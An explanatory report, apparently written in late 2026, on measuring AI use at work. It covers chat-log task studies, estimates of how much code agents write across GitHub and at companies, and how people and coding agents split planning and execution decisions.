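Anthropic also compared wages with how much computing conversations use, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors ($80 an hour against $37), and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. There are large exceptions, though. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use about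 a twentieth as many tokens.

When occupations are split into three groups by wage, a typical conversation in the top group uses 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the bottom group. Almost all of the difference arises because Claude writes 1.34 times as much per turn and the user takes 1.53 times as many turns. Users also choose stronger models more often for better-paid work. In February 2026, for each extra $10 of hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus, then Anthropic's strongest class of model, was 1.5 percentage points higher on Claude.ai and 2.8 points higher in the API.

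Anthropic takes the extra turns as a sign that people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, so AI looks more like a complement to their work than a replacement for it. But extra turns could also mean that users had to correct more of Claude's mistakes. The wages are for the occupation that O\*NET links to the task, and the actual user may earn much more or less.

### ChatGPT and Copilot

OpenAI published its first large study of consumer use, *How people are using ChatGPT*, in September 2025. About 70% of queries were unrelated to work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Nearly half of all use was "asking" (seeking information or advice), and 40% was "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something or complete a task). Writing was the largest work use, but people mostly wanted ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate their own text (Euronews, 2025).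 Only 4% of all queries were about programming.

The study also sorted work messages by O\*NET activity, and eight in ten fell into two broad groups: obtaining or interpreting information, and making decisions or solving problems. A lawyer's request for a critique of a draft contract could count as "writing" when sorted by topic and as "solving problems" when sorted by activity.

OpenAI's October 2026 update, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Rijo (2026) reports the main results in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, an article for the trade site PPC Land. In the first quarter of 2026, making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of US work requests, thinking creatively for 15.6%, and writing up or recording information for 11.8%. Over the preceding year, the share of requests for advice rose from 5.5%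 to 9.0%, while the share for "interacting with computers", the category that includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7%.

In *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers classified 200,000 Copilot conversations from 2024 both by what the user was trying to do and by what the AI did. Users most often wanted to gather information or write something, while the AI most often provided information, wrote, taught or advised. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the AI's is giving instructions, so recording only the user's activity would make it look as if the AI had done the repair.

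In all three companies' data, people use chat products mainly for information and text, often for help with work they then do themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI also find that use is spreading across more activities. Across 74 countries, the ten most common work activities on ChatGPT fell from an average of 56.0% of work requests in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Bick and colleagues compared the companies' figures with their own survey and found much weaker agreement at the level of single tasks.

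The sources differ most on coding. Coding makes up about a third of Claude.ai conversations, but Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, puts coding help at 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. The ChatGPT figure includes personal requests, and ChatGPT's users are less technical as a group. OpenAI's consumer data also leave out company accounts and Codex, its coding agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use within OpenAI. Coding's share of ChatGPT requests can therefore fall even as people delegate more coding to AI.

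### Why the automation share is hard to read

The automation share seems the natural measure of whether people are delegating more. On Claude.ai it rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Most of this change came from "directive" conversations, in which the user gives an instruction and Claude carries it out with little discussion. Their share rose from 27% to 39%, then fell to 32%.

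The automation share in chat logs can fall even if nobody delegates less, because the most automated work tends to move from chat to other products. Suppose a chat service has 100 conversations, 50 of them automated. Programmers then move 30 coding conversations, 25 of them automated, to an agent. The chat service is left with 70 conversations, 25 of them automated, so its automation share falls from 50% to 36%. People still delegate as much as before, and the programmers may well delegate more with an agent.

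Anthropic reports that the automated share of API traffic "decreased sharply" between November 2025 and February 2026. Over the same period, Claude Code was becoming a large part of the sampled traffic. Its long sessions are sampled as separate records, and a record from the middle of a session may look like back-and-forth even if a person gave only the first instruction. This may explain the decrease, but it hasn't been established.

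The mix of users also changes. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier gave fewer directive instructions than newer users and more often refined the work over several rounds. An influx of beginners would therefore raise the automation share even if each person's habits stayed the same. Experienced users' conversations also had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher, and still about 3 points higher when users were compared on the same tasks. Heavy delegation in chat is thus not a reliable sign of skill with AI, although it is unclear whether practice made these users better or the less successful ones had stopped using Claude.

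Between August and November 2025, Anthropic also switched its classifying model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It had found earlier that such changes have "modest" effects, but automation fell by only four points over those months, so even a modest effect could account for part of the fall. In the same period, Claude gained persistent memory and the ability to create files, which may have encouraged people to work on a task in several rounds.

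Outsiders cannot easily separate these effects, because the conversations belong to the companies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that published analyses often address the lab's questions rather than those of independent researchers. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic still collected the data.

### How much of an occupation the logs cover

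By November 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in earlier research. The 49% figure pools all samples to date, so it can only rise. It also counts a task that fills half the week the same as one that comes up twice a year.

Anthropic therefore introduced "effective AI coverage", which also takes account of working time and success:

effective coverage = sum over all tasks of (w × u × s)

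The weight w is the task's share of the worker's time, and the weights add up to 1. The variable u is 1 if the task appears in the usage data and 0 otherwise. The variable s is the share of conversations on the task that Claude rates as successful. The table applies the formula to an insurance job with three invented tasks.

| Task | w | u | s | w × u × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read claim files and summarize them | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
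| Write letters to claimants | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Inspect damaged property | 0.3 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Effective coverage | | | | 0.52 |

Two of the three tasks appear in the logs, so a simple count would give 67%, while effective coverage is 52%. If inspections took 70% of the time, reading files 20% and letters 10%, the count would still be 67%, but effective coverage would drop to 22%.

As with observed exposure, neither number measures how much of the job people delegate. Suppose insurance staff use AI for 20% of the claim files and 10% of the letters. Replacing the two 1s with 0.2 and 0.1 lowers the result to about 9%. Usage logs cannot supply these figures because they leave out everyone who does the task without AI.

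The weighting greatly affects the results for some occupations. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their day, so their effective coverage is among the highest. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time. Radiologists have high effective coverage because Claude often rates itself successful at interpreting medical images and writing reports on them. Some of those images may well come from patients asking about their own scans, in which case the coverage figure is weak evidence of what radiologists delegate.

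Success rates in the logs can be compared with METR's time horizons. In API traffic, success falls from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those of five hours or more, and crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai it falls more slowly, and the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Users there can correct Claude along the way, which breaks a long task into shorter ones. They may also avoid bringing tasks they expect Claude to fail, so these rates probably overstate how well Claude would do on a random sample of their work.

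Observed exposure, the company's other measure, does not use success rates. The computer and mathematical group averages 33%, far below its theoretical score, but computer programmers within the group reach 75%. Data entry keyers score 67%, and customer service representatives also rank near the top, partly because firms use the API to answer questions about payments and billing. Observed exposure is zero for 30% of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. The company found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers compared with this group.

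### What Claude users expect

In its survey on reported exposure, Anthropic linked each respondent's answers to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions from May and June 2026. Respondents also estimated what share of their tasks AI would be able to do on its own in 12 months. Nearly six in ten chose a higher range for next year than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

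Today's estimates are higher in occupations with more theoretical and observed exposure to AI, but the expected increase is about the same across occupations, including for software engineers and construction managers. Anthropic describes this as a "rising tide" of capability. The answer format may explain some of the similarity, because with only five bands to choose from, many people who expect progress will pick the next one up.

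People with at least 15 years of experience put the current share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When asked what AI will never be able to do, respondents most often described tasks that need judgment and knowledge of the situation. The most experienced respondents were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

Survey respondents who used Claude in the most automated way gave higher estimates of what AI can do and were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They also reported learning as much as other users did, though people are poor judges of whether their own skills are fading. The survey does not show whether they learned what Claude can do by delegating to it or delegated because they already thought it was capable.

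The sample differs from the workforce in ways that probably raise respondents' estimates of how much of their work AI can do. It has many computer workers and lacks infrequent users, and managers make up 23% of respondents but 7% of US employment. Only 12% of respondents were women, whose automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's in similar occupations. Since estimates rise with automated use, a sample with more women and more occasional users would probably have given lower estimates.

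## How much code AI agents write

Usage logs show that coding is the largest use of Claude, but not how much of the code it writes ends up in software. To find out, researchers search repositories, where developers keep a project's code and its change history. Some companies ask developers for estimates, and others publish their own figures. The results range from under 1% to over 90%.

### How researchers recognize AI-written code

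To estimate how much code AI agents write, researchers usually look for marks that an agent or its user left around the code, or rely on the coding tool's records or developers' memory. They rarely judge from the code itself.

| Evidence | What it consists of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on commits | The commit's record names an agent as author or co-author | Agents that don't sign, and developers who turn the signature off or commit the agent's work themselves |
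| Configuration files | A file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md tells an agent how to work in the project | How much the agent did, and developers who keep these files elsewhere |
| Branch names and pull-request labels | A pull request comes from a branch with an agent's prefix, or has a label such as "codex" | Work outside such pull requests, and users who change the prefix or remove the label |
| Tool telemetry | The coding tool logs the code it generated or the suggestions a developer accepted | Code from other tools, and later edits or deletions |
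| Developers' estimates | A survey asks what share of their code AI wrote | Whatever people misremember or misjudge |

Whether an agent's work is marked depends heavily on settings. Claude Code signs its commits unless the user turns this off. OpenAI's Codex doesn't, so researchers have to find its work through pull requests. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found developers who had written long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign, or had set up a script to remove the labels that Codex adds.

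Relying on these marks can also overstate how much code agents wrote. A co-author line looks the same whether the agent wrote everything or the developer rewrote most of it. Many teams also "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one. If an agent helped with only one of five commits, researchers may have to count the whole combined commit as AI-assisted.

### Established projects on GitHub

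Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for traces of 63 coding tools. They left out copies of other projects and required at least 10 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and recent activity. These filters exclude most of what is on GitHub, including abandoned experiments and student exercises. They also checked about 400 flagged commits, 400 files and 400 pull requests by hand and found few clear errors (eight among the 399 commits, for example).

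On February 21, 2026, 12.1% of the projects had agent files or mentioned them in the list of files that version control should ignore. Another 10.1% had neither but had commits that the researchers could trace to an agent. Adding the two gives the lower estimate of adoption, 22.2%.

The upper estimate, 28.7%, includes an estimate of undetected use. Of the projects with agent files, 61% also had traceable commits, so a search of commits alone would have missed 39% of these adopters. If it missed the same share of adopters among projects without agent files, that group would contain about 21,220 adopters (12,951 / 0.6103), not just the 12,951 found through commits. This assumption is hard to test because it concerns projects that leave no trace.

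Adoption has grown quickly. The same researchers put it at 15 to 19% in mid-October 2025, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and at 32 to 38% by the end of May 2026. A project stays in the count after a single marked commit, so the figure would barely fall if developers stopped using agents. But some projects that seem to have stopped are probably still using them. Robbes and colleagues looked at 500 projects where marked commits had fallen to zero, and half had since added or updated agent files.

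These percentages are shares of projects, not of code. In the median project with marked commits, only 6.7% of commits since adoption carried a mark. The share was above 18.6% in a quarter of these projects, and about one in twenty had marks on most of their commits. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The 2,361 projects in its sample had 25,264 pull requests from agents, an average of about 11 per project, but a small group of projects accounted for most of the intensive use.

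Large projects were more likely than small ones to have agent files, but a smaller share of their commits had marks. Age made a bigger difference than size, with agent files in about 26% of projects no more than a year old and 8% of those over ten years old.

The team also classified 790 commits that Claude Code co-authored. New features made up 36% and bug fixes 30%, while routine upkeep, such as updating the outside libraries a project uses, made up 7%. An earlier study of human commits found 17% new features and 31% upkeep. So developers seem to give agents much of the central work of programming. Part of the difference, though, arises because agents are most common in young projects, which need new features, and because older kinds of bots already handle many updates.

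### Projects started since August 2025

Agents are far more common in new projects than in older ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues repeated the search in early April 2026 for *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), using 12,794 projects created after August 29, 2025. They estimated that 72 to 76% of these used agents, compared with 26 to 33% of the older projects at the same date. In the median new project with marked commits, close to 30% of commits were marked, about three times the share in older projects. In the top quarter of these new projects, the share was around 75% or higher.

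Even these figures may be too low. Commits with no sign of AI added a median of 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more per commit, and suspect that many of the commits in the new projects contain unmarked AI code. But starting a project involves writing larger pieces of code than maintaining one, so people may have written some of the additional lines themselves.

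The sample may exaggerate adoption. To be included, a project had to reach 100 commits within a few months of its creation, which is easier with an agent. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, built by people who already like using them. One developer created more repositories with agent traces during the study than Microsoft did. The 72% figure therefore applies to busy new projects, and the share among all new software could be quite different.

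### Pull requests in late 2026

More recently, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found that 30.1% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages carried an agent's mark in October 2026. The share was highest for Swift, used mainly for Apple devices, at 42.6%, and only 16.3% for Vue, a framework for building web pages.

Amplifying also checked the 1,805 most recent public pull requests in two sampling windows, the later one on October 31, and found marks on 21%. Sampling error is only about two points either way, so it doesn't explain the gap between 21% and the monthly figure of 30%. The smaller sample uses exact counts, while the monthly figure probably relies partly on estimates, and the two may not cover the same languages. GitHub receives so many pull requests that the smaller sample may represent only a few minutes of activity, and October 31 was a Saturday.

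Another 8.4% of the sampled pull requests came from ordinary bots that update a project's outside libraries. Excluding those pull requests, as Robbes and colleagues do in their counts, would raise the agents' share to about 23%.

Claude Code alone had marked 19.4% of the sample, which was nearly all the visible agent work. Claude Code is popular, but it also signs its work by default. The command-line version of Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and most work in the Cursor editor leave no public mark, and squashing commits can delete Claude Code's marks as well. Amplifying therefore treats its counts as minimums. It estimates that Claude Code signs about 3 million public commits a week, but doesn't give this as a share of all public commits.

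Programming language seems to matter more for whether developers use agents than for how much they use them. Among established projects that already had marked commits, Robbes and colleagues found that agents' share of commits was similar in most languages, including C, C++ and Rust, where they had expected it to be lower. But Rust's share of projects with agents rose from 5.3% among the older adopters to 10.5% among the new ones, while Java's fell from 3.1% to 0.7%. Rust's share may have grown because its tools reject many mistakes before a program runs, which gives an agent immediate feedback.

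### Fifteen projects that other software depends on

*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, covers a very different part of public code. RedMonk chose 15 widely used open-source projects, five each with small, medium and large groups of contributors, and searched their commits for marks naming an AI tool as author or co-author.

Only dozens of the about 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026 had such a mark. RedMonk puts the share at less than 1%, and even 99 marked commits would be about 0.4%. Nearly half the projects had no marked commits.

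The true share must be higher, because RedMonk counted only commits marked as an agent's work, and squashing removed some of the commit history from its data. RedMonk also favored projects written in C, and a few large projects supplied most of the commits. Amplifying's data suggest that agent-marked work in C and C++ roughly quadrupled between August and October 2026, after RedMonk's period ended, though a change in how tools mark their work could explain part of this sudden rise.

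RedMonk measured only the code that maintainers, the people who run these projects, had accepted, rather than everything submitted to them. It cites reports that maintainers are turning away AI-written submissions. Some maintainers are instead using more AI-written code. RedMonk gives the example of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which has moved from mostly human-written to machine-written code.

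Just over half of the 15 projects had at least one marked commit, so they would count as adopters by the method Robbes and colleagues used. The same 15 projects can therefore have an adoption rate above 50% and a visible AI share of commits below 1%.

### What developers estimate

Public repositories don't include the private code that companies write. Robbes and colleagues think agent use is probably higher in private code, because agents are expensive and employers often pay for them. Much of the evidence about private code comes from asking developers.

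DX, a company that measures the productivity of software teams, asks developers at more than 500 organizations each quarter how much of their merged code AI wrote. DX's *AI Assisted Engineering Q1 Impact Report* counts code as written by AI if AI generated it and developers merged it without major rewriting. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports an average of 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% the quarter before. Developers who used AI every day reported a share of 30.8%.

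DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) put the share at 52.7% one quarter later. But it also gave the two earlier quarters as 24% and 34%, each higher than DX had first published. DX had planned to compare its survey with automatic measurements, so it may have changed its method, its sample or both. If it measured all three quarters in the new series the same way, the share still rose by nearly 19 points in three months. DX's customers pay to measure their developers' productivity, so they may adopt AI sooner than other companies.

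Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed people who did. They estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Sonar's wording probably explains much of the difference from DX's 22% for late 2025. If AI drafts a function and the developer then rewrites most of it, the function counts toward Sonar's figure but not DX's.

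In January 2026, 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool for coding at work, and 74% had adopted a specialized coding tool. These figures come from a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, as summarized by Digital Applied (2026), a vendor. The share of developers who use AI therefore has little room left to rise, but DX found that AI wrote 27.4% of merged code in the same quarter. Even in the profession that uses AI most, the share of people who use it can be much higher than the share of work it does.

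### What companies report about their own code

Anthropic published the highest figure, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a contribution, so the figure could refer to lines, commits or something else. It covers one month of new work, not all the company's code. This distinction is easy to miss in headlines such as Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) ("Claude already writes 90% of Anthropic's code").

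The prospectus also says that daily code volume per engineer is more than 45 times its 2024 level. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the other 10% would be more than 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing that much more themselves. If their own output had not changed since 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%, which fits "more than 90%". Alternatively, the remaining 10% may include unmarked AI code, as Robbes and colleagues suspect of the new GitHub projects, or the two figures may count different things.

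AI generated 75% of new code at Google in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers approved the code, but approval doesn't show how much they changed it. The phrase "new code" suggests that Google counts lines or characters, not commits. By October, Pichai no longer considered the percentage relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*).

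Meta has older figures, measured differently, for CodeCompose, a tool that suggests code as developers type. Developers at Meta accepted 22% of its suggestions, and the tool generated 8% of the company's code. A company could quote either figure for the same tool, but only the second is a share of the code produced.

The companies' public repositories can't be used to check these statements. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 26% of 938 public Microsoft repositories, 15% of Meta's 108 and 10% of Google's 629. Google's 10% is the share of public repositories in which anyone had set up an agent, and most of Google's code is private, so the figure doesn't contradict Pichai's 75%.

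### Why the figures range from under 1% to over 90%

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | Date | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | Commits with an AI mark | About 24,000 commits in 15 critical projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests with an agent's mark | 1,805 recent public pull requests | Late October 2026 | 21% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests with an agent's mark | Public pull requests in 32 languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
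| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of an agent | 128,018 established projects | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of an agent | 12,794 new projects | April 2026 | 72–76% |
| Reock | Developers' estimates of AI-written code | Merged code at 500+ organizations | First quarter of 2026 | 27.4% |
| DX | AI-written code, method unclear | Code at 500+ organizations | Second quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |
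| Sonar, in EconoTimes | Estimates of code that AI wrote or significantly assisted | Code that 1,149 respondents contributed | 2025 | 42% |
| Google, in EconoTimes | AI-generated code that engineers approved | Google's new code | April 2026 | 75% |
| Anthropic, in Montoro | Contributions by Claude, unit not specified | Anthropic's code contributions | September 2026 | Over 90% |

Estimates of how much code an agent writes can differ widely even for a single team, depending on the measure. Suppose a team merges 100 commits, 60 written by an agent with 30 added lines each and 40 written by people with 10 added lines each. These sizes match the medians for AI-assisted and human commits in the older GitHub projects. The agent wrote 60% of the commits but 82% of the added lines. If developers committed half of the agent's work under their own names, a search for the marks agents leave would find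 only 30% of the team's commits. If they turned off the agent's signature, the search would find none.

Missing marks probably don't explain the whole gap between RedMonk's projects and Anthropic, however. If AI had written even 30% of the commits RedMonk examined, at least 29 of every 30 AI-written commits would have to lack a mark. That is possible in a project that systematically removes marks, but unlikely across all 15 projects. More plausibly, the maintainers of old, critical software accept much less AI-written code than a company that makes coding agents does.

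## How people and agents divide the work

An agent can write nearly all the code in a change while a person makes most of the decisions about what the change should do. Counts of AI-written lines and commits don't show who made those decisions. To find out, Anthropic has analyzed transcripts of agent sessions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have studied how their own staff work with agents.

### One session, step by step

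Take the billing program that charges sales tax twice on discounted orders. An engineer who looks after the company's billing might fix it with an agent as follows:

1. The engineer gives an instruction: tax discounted orders only once, and don't change past invoices.
2. The agent carries out a chain of actions. It searches the files, finds two functions that both add tax, and runs a test order for $100 with 20% off and a 10% tax. The program charges $96.80 instead of $88. The agent removes one of the two calculations, writes a test and runs it.
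3. The agent checks in. It reports that the total is now $88 and lists the files it changed.
4. The engineer corrects it. In many US states, a discount from a manufacturer's coupon doesn't reduce the tax, because the manufacturer pays the shop back. The agent now handles the two kinds of discount separately, adds a second test and reports again.
5. The engineer reads the change, accepts it and merges it.

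Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people who used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four rounds of prompt and response. In each round, Claude took around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100, and wrote about 2,400 words. In 56% of sessions, the main purpose was to write, fix or test code or to coordinate other agents. Another 17% were for running and configuring software, 14% for planning a change or understanding an existing system, and 13% for data analysis or prose.

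### People plan and the agent executes

Anthropic divides the decisions in a session into planning and execution. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. In the billing example, the engineer decided to tax orders once, to leave past invoices alone and to treat coupons differently, while the agent decided to tax the price after the discount. The engineer made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%, and none of the execution decisions.

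In the study, a Claude model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude did more between prompts when it had more control. It took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

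The 70% figure partly reflects how these sessions start. A person asks for something, which is already a planning decision. The method also counts every decision equally, whether it shapes the whole project or is minor. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code activity. People probably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions.

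### Expertise matters more than a coding job

Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert at a Python task by stating exactly which accounting rules the script must enforce.

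Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Experts therefore delegate more with each instruction, and their sessions also turn out better.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
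| Failed with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad occupational group of user (software or other). Most of the improvement occurs between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit.

A session counts as a "verified success" only if Claude judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains firm evidence, such as a passed test suite, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. A session can produce good work and still miss this standard because nobody ran a test or confirmed the result, so the roughly two thirds of sessions outside the 28–33% did not necessarily fail.

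The same limitation affects the comparison between novices and experts. Experts are more likely to ask for tests, and passed tests count as evidence of success. Claude also rates expertise and judges the outcome from the same transcript, so a smooth session may make the user look more knowledgeable. Anthropic checked some labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in over 90% of the sessions that its classifier had labeled as creating or modifying code. But those records can't show whether a user understood tax law or whether anyone used the code afterward.

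In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations succeeded only slightly more often than everyone else. They reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for others, and at least partial success 89% of the time, compared with 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, though Anthropic notes that they may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

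Claude inferred occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary and legal or financial documents, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing contract clauses counts as a lawyer if the session contains such clues. People in each occupation also choose their own tasks, and software engineers may choose harder ones. The lawyers and accountants who try a coding agent are probably unusual in their professions, so the narrow gap may not hold for their colleagues.

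Over the seven months, people used Claude Code for a wider mix of work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. It rose by 43% for building new software and 32% for fixing code, so the changing mix of work doesn't fully explain the increase. These are rough prices for the tasks people attempted, whether or not Claude completed them.

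### What Anthropic's engineers delegated in 2025

Transcripts don't show which work people choose to do without AI. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about this and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check.

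The engineers mostly delegated tasks that were easy to check, separate from the rest of a project, low-stakes or boring. They kept high-level design and decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organization. They also kept many tasks they could finish in under ten minutes, because explaining the background to Claude would take too long. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and someone with less experience might have missed the danger.

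Some engineers spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to debug its code or understand code they hadn't written. Others worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise it. In the same study, the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. New features grew from 14% to 37% of internal use, and design and planning grew from 1% to 10%. The engineers said that what they delegate keeps changing.

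Surveys like this one depend on people judging their own work accurately. METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. The reviewers objected to the survey's sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. The 2025 survey also had a small sample, and it vaguely defined its most important term.

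In a later study, three independent groups analyzed roughly 250,000 conversations in Claude.ai and Claude Code and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). This is consistent with the engineers' 0–20%, since a person can delegate an important task and still check every line of the result.

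### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Wilmers and colleagues reported in October 2026 that, by August, the agents Anthropic's employees directed were logging six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. Dominguez (2026) notes in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that the ratio was 19 to one in the research departments. If agents that run without anyone directing them are included, agent hours had already passed employee hours in March.

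*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains how the company calculated the ratio of agent hours to employee hours. The company added up the running time of all interactive agents, including the subagents that an agent starts to handle parts of a task. Running time includes generating text and using tools but excludes waits of more than 30 minutes. The company then divided the total by an estimate of employee hours that assumes each employee works 40 hours a week. If employees work 50 hours a week, the ratio drops from 6 to 4.8.

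An agent hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work. Suppose an engineer starts three agents on the same bug, lets each run for an hour and keeps the best fix. That counts as three agent hours, although two of them produced nothing useful. An agent may also take five minutes to draft a document that would take a person a day, or spend two hours on an approach that an experienced engineer would have rejected at once. And if an agent becomes twice as fast, its hours fall by half even though it does the same amount of work.

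The ratio also can't be compared with the 0–20% from the 2025 survey, which is the share of work people said they could hand over completely. The ratio measures how long agents run, and an engineer could keep six agents busy all day while still checking everything they produce.

Output figures are somewhat more informative. Dominguez reports that commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, contracts per legal employee 3.1 times, and deals per salesperson 1.7 times. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly in the same months, which could by itself lead to more deals and contracts. The researchers therefore made a month-by-month comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who hadn't. Code output rose after adoption. Engineers also deleted or reverted the agents' code no more often than code they had written themselves in the same month and directory.

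However, the engineers chose when to start using agents, and if some started just as they began a large coding project, their output would have risen anyway. The comparison of deletions is more convincing because it holds the person and the part of the code base constant, but people may also give agents the tasks that are least likely to go wrong.

### Human attention as a bottleneck

Agents spend about 80% of the time in Anthropic's interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. In a 100-minute session, an agent twice as fast would save about 10 minutes, while a person who replied twice as fast would save about 40. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. The Decoder, a news site, cites the same law in reporting that human code review had become a new bottleneck at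 Anthropic.

The long waits don't prove that employees are overloaded. Someone who runs five agents and answers them one at a time will leave most of them waiting at any moment. A waiting agent costs much less than a waiting employee, so it may make sense to run more agents than one person can attend to. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the company doesn't discuss whether keeping its agents busy matters to the business.

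Reading is a more serious constraint. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' weekly output into reading time, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output per person |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

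The 424 hours correspond to about 6.4 million words, more than any engineer could read in a 168-hour week, so engineers must decide which parts to check and which to trust. Much of this text, such as abandoned drafts or messages between agents, may not need reading, but the agents are of limited help in identifying the parts that matter. One engineer compared them to small children who are equally upset whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. Hochstein, a software engineer, connects the problem to an argument from automation research more than twenty years ago, that a machine needs some model of what its human partners are doing to coordinate with them.

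Employees have responded by building tools to manage agents and by having agents review one another. Anthropic calls this "meta-work". It rose from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and includes writing reusable instructions, planning work for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting how to work with them. One engineer set up an agent to sort requests from other agents.

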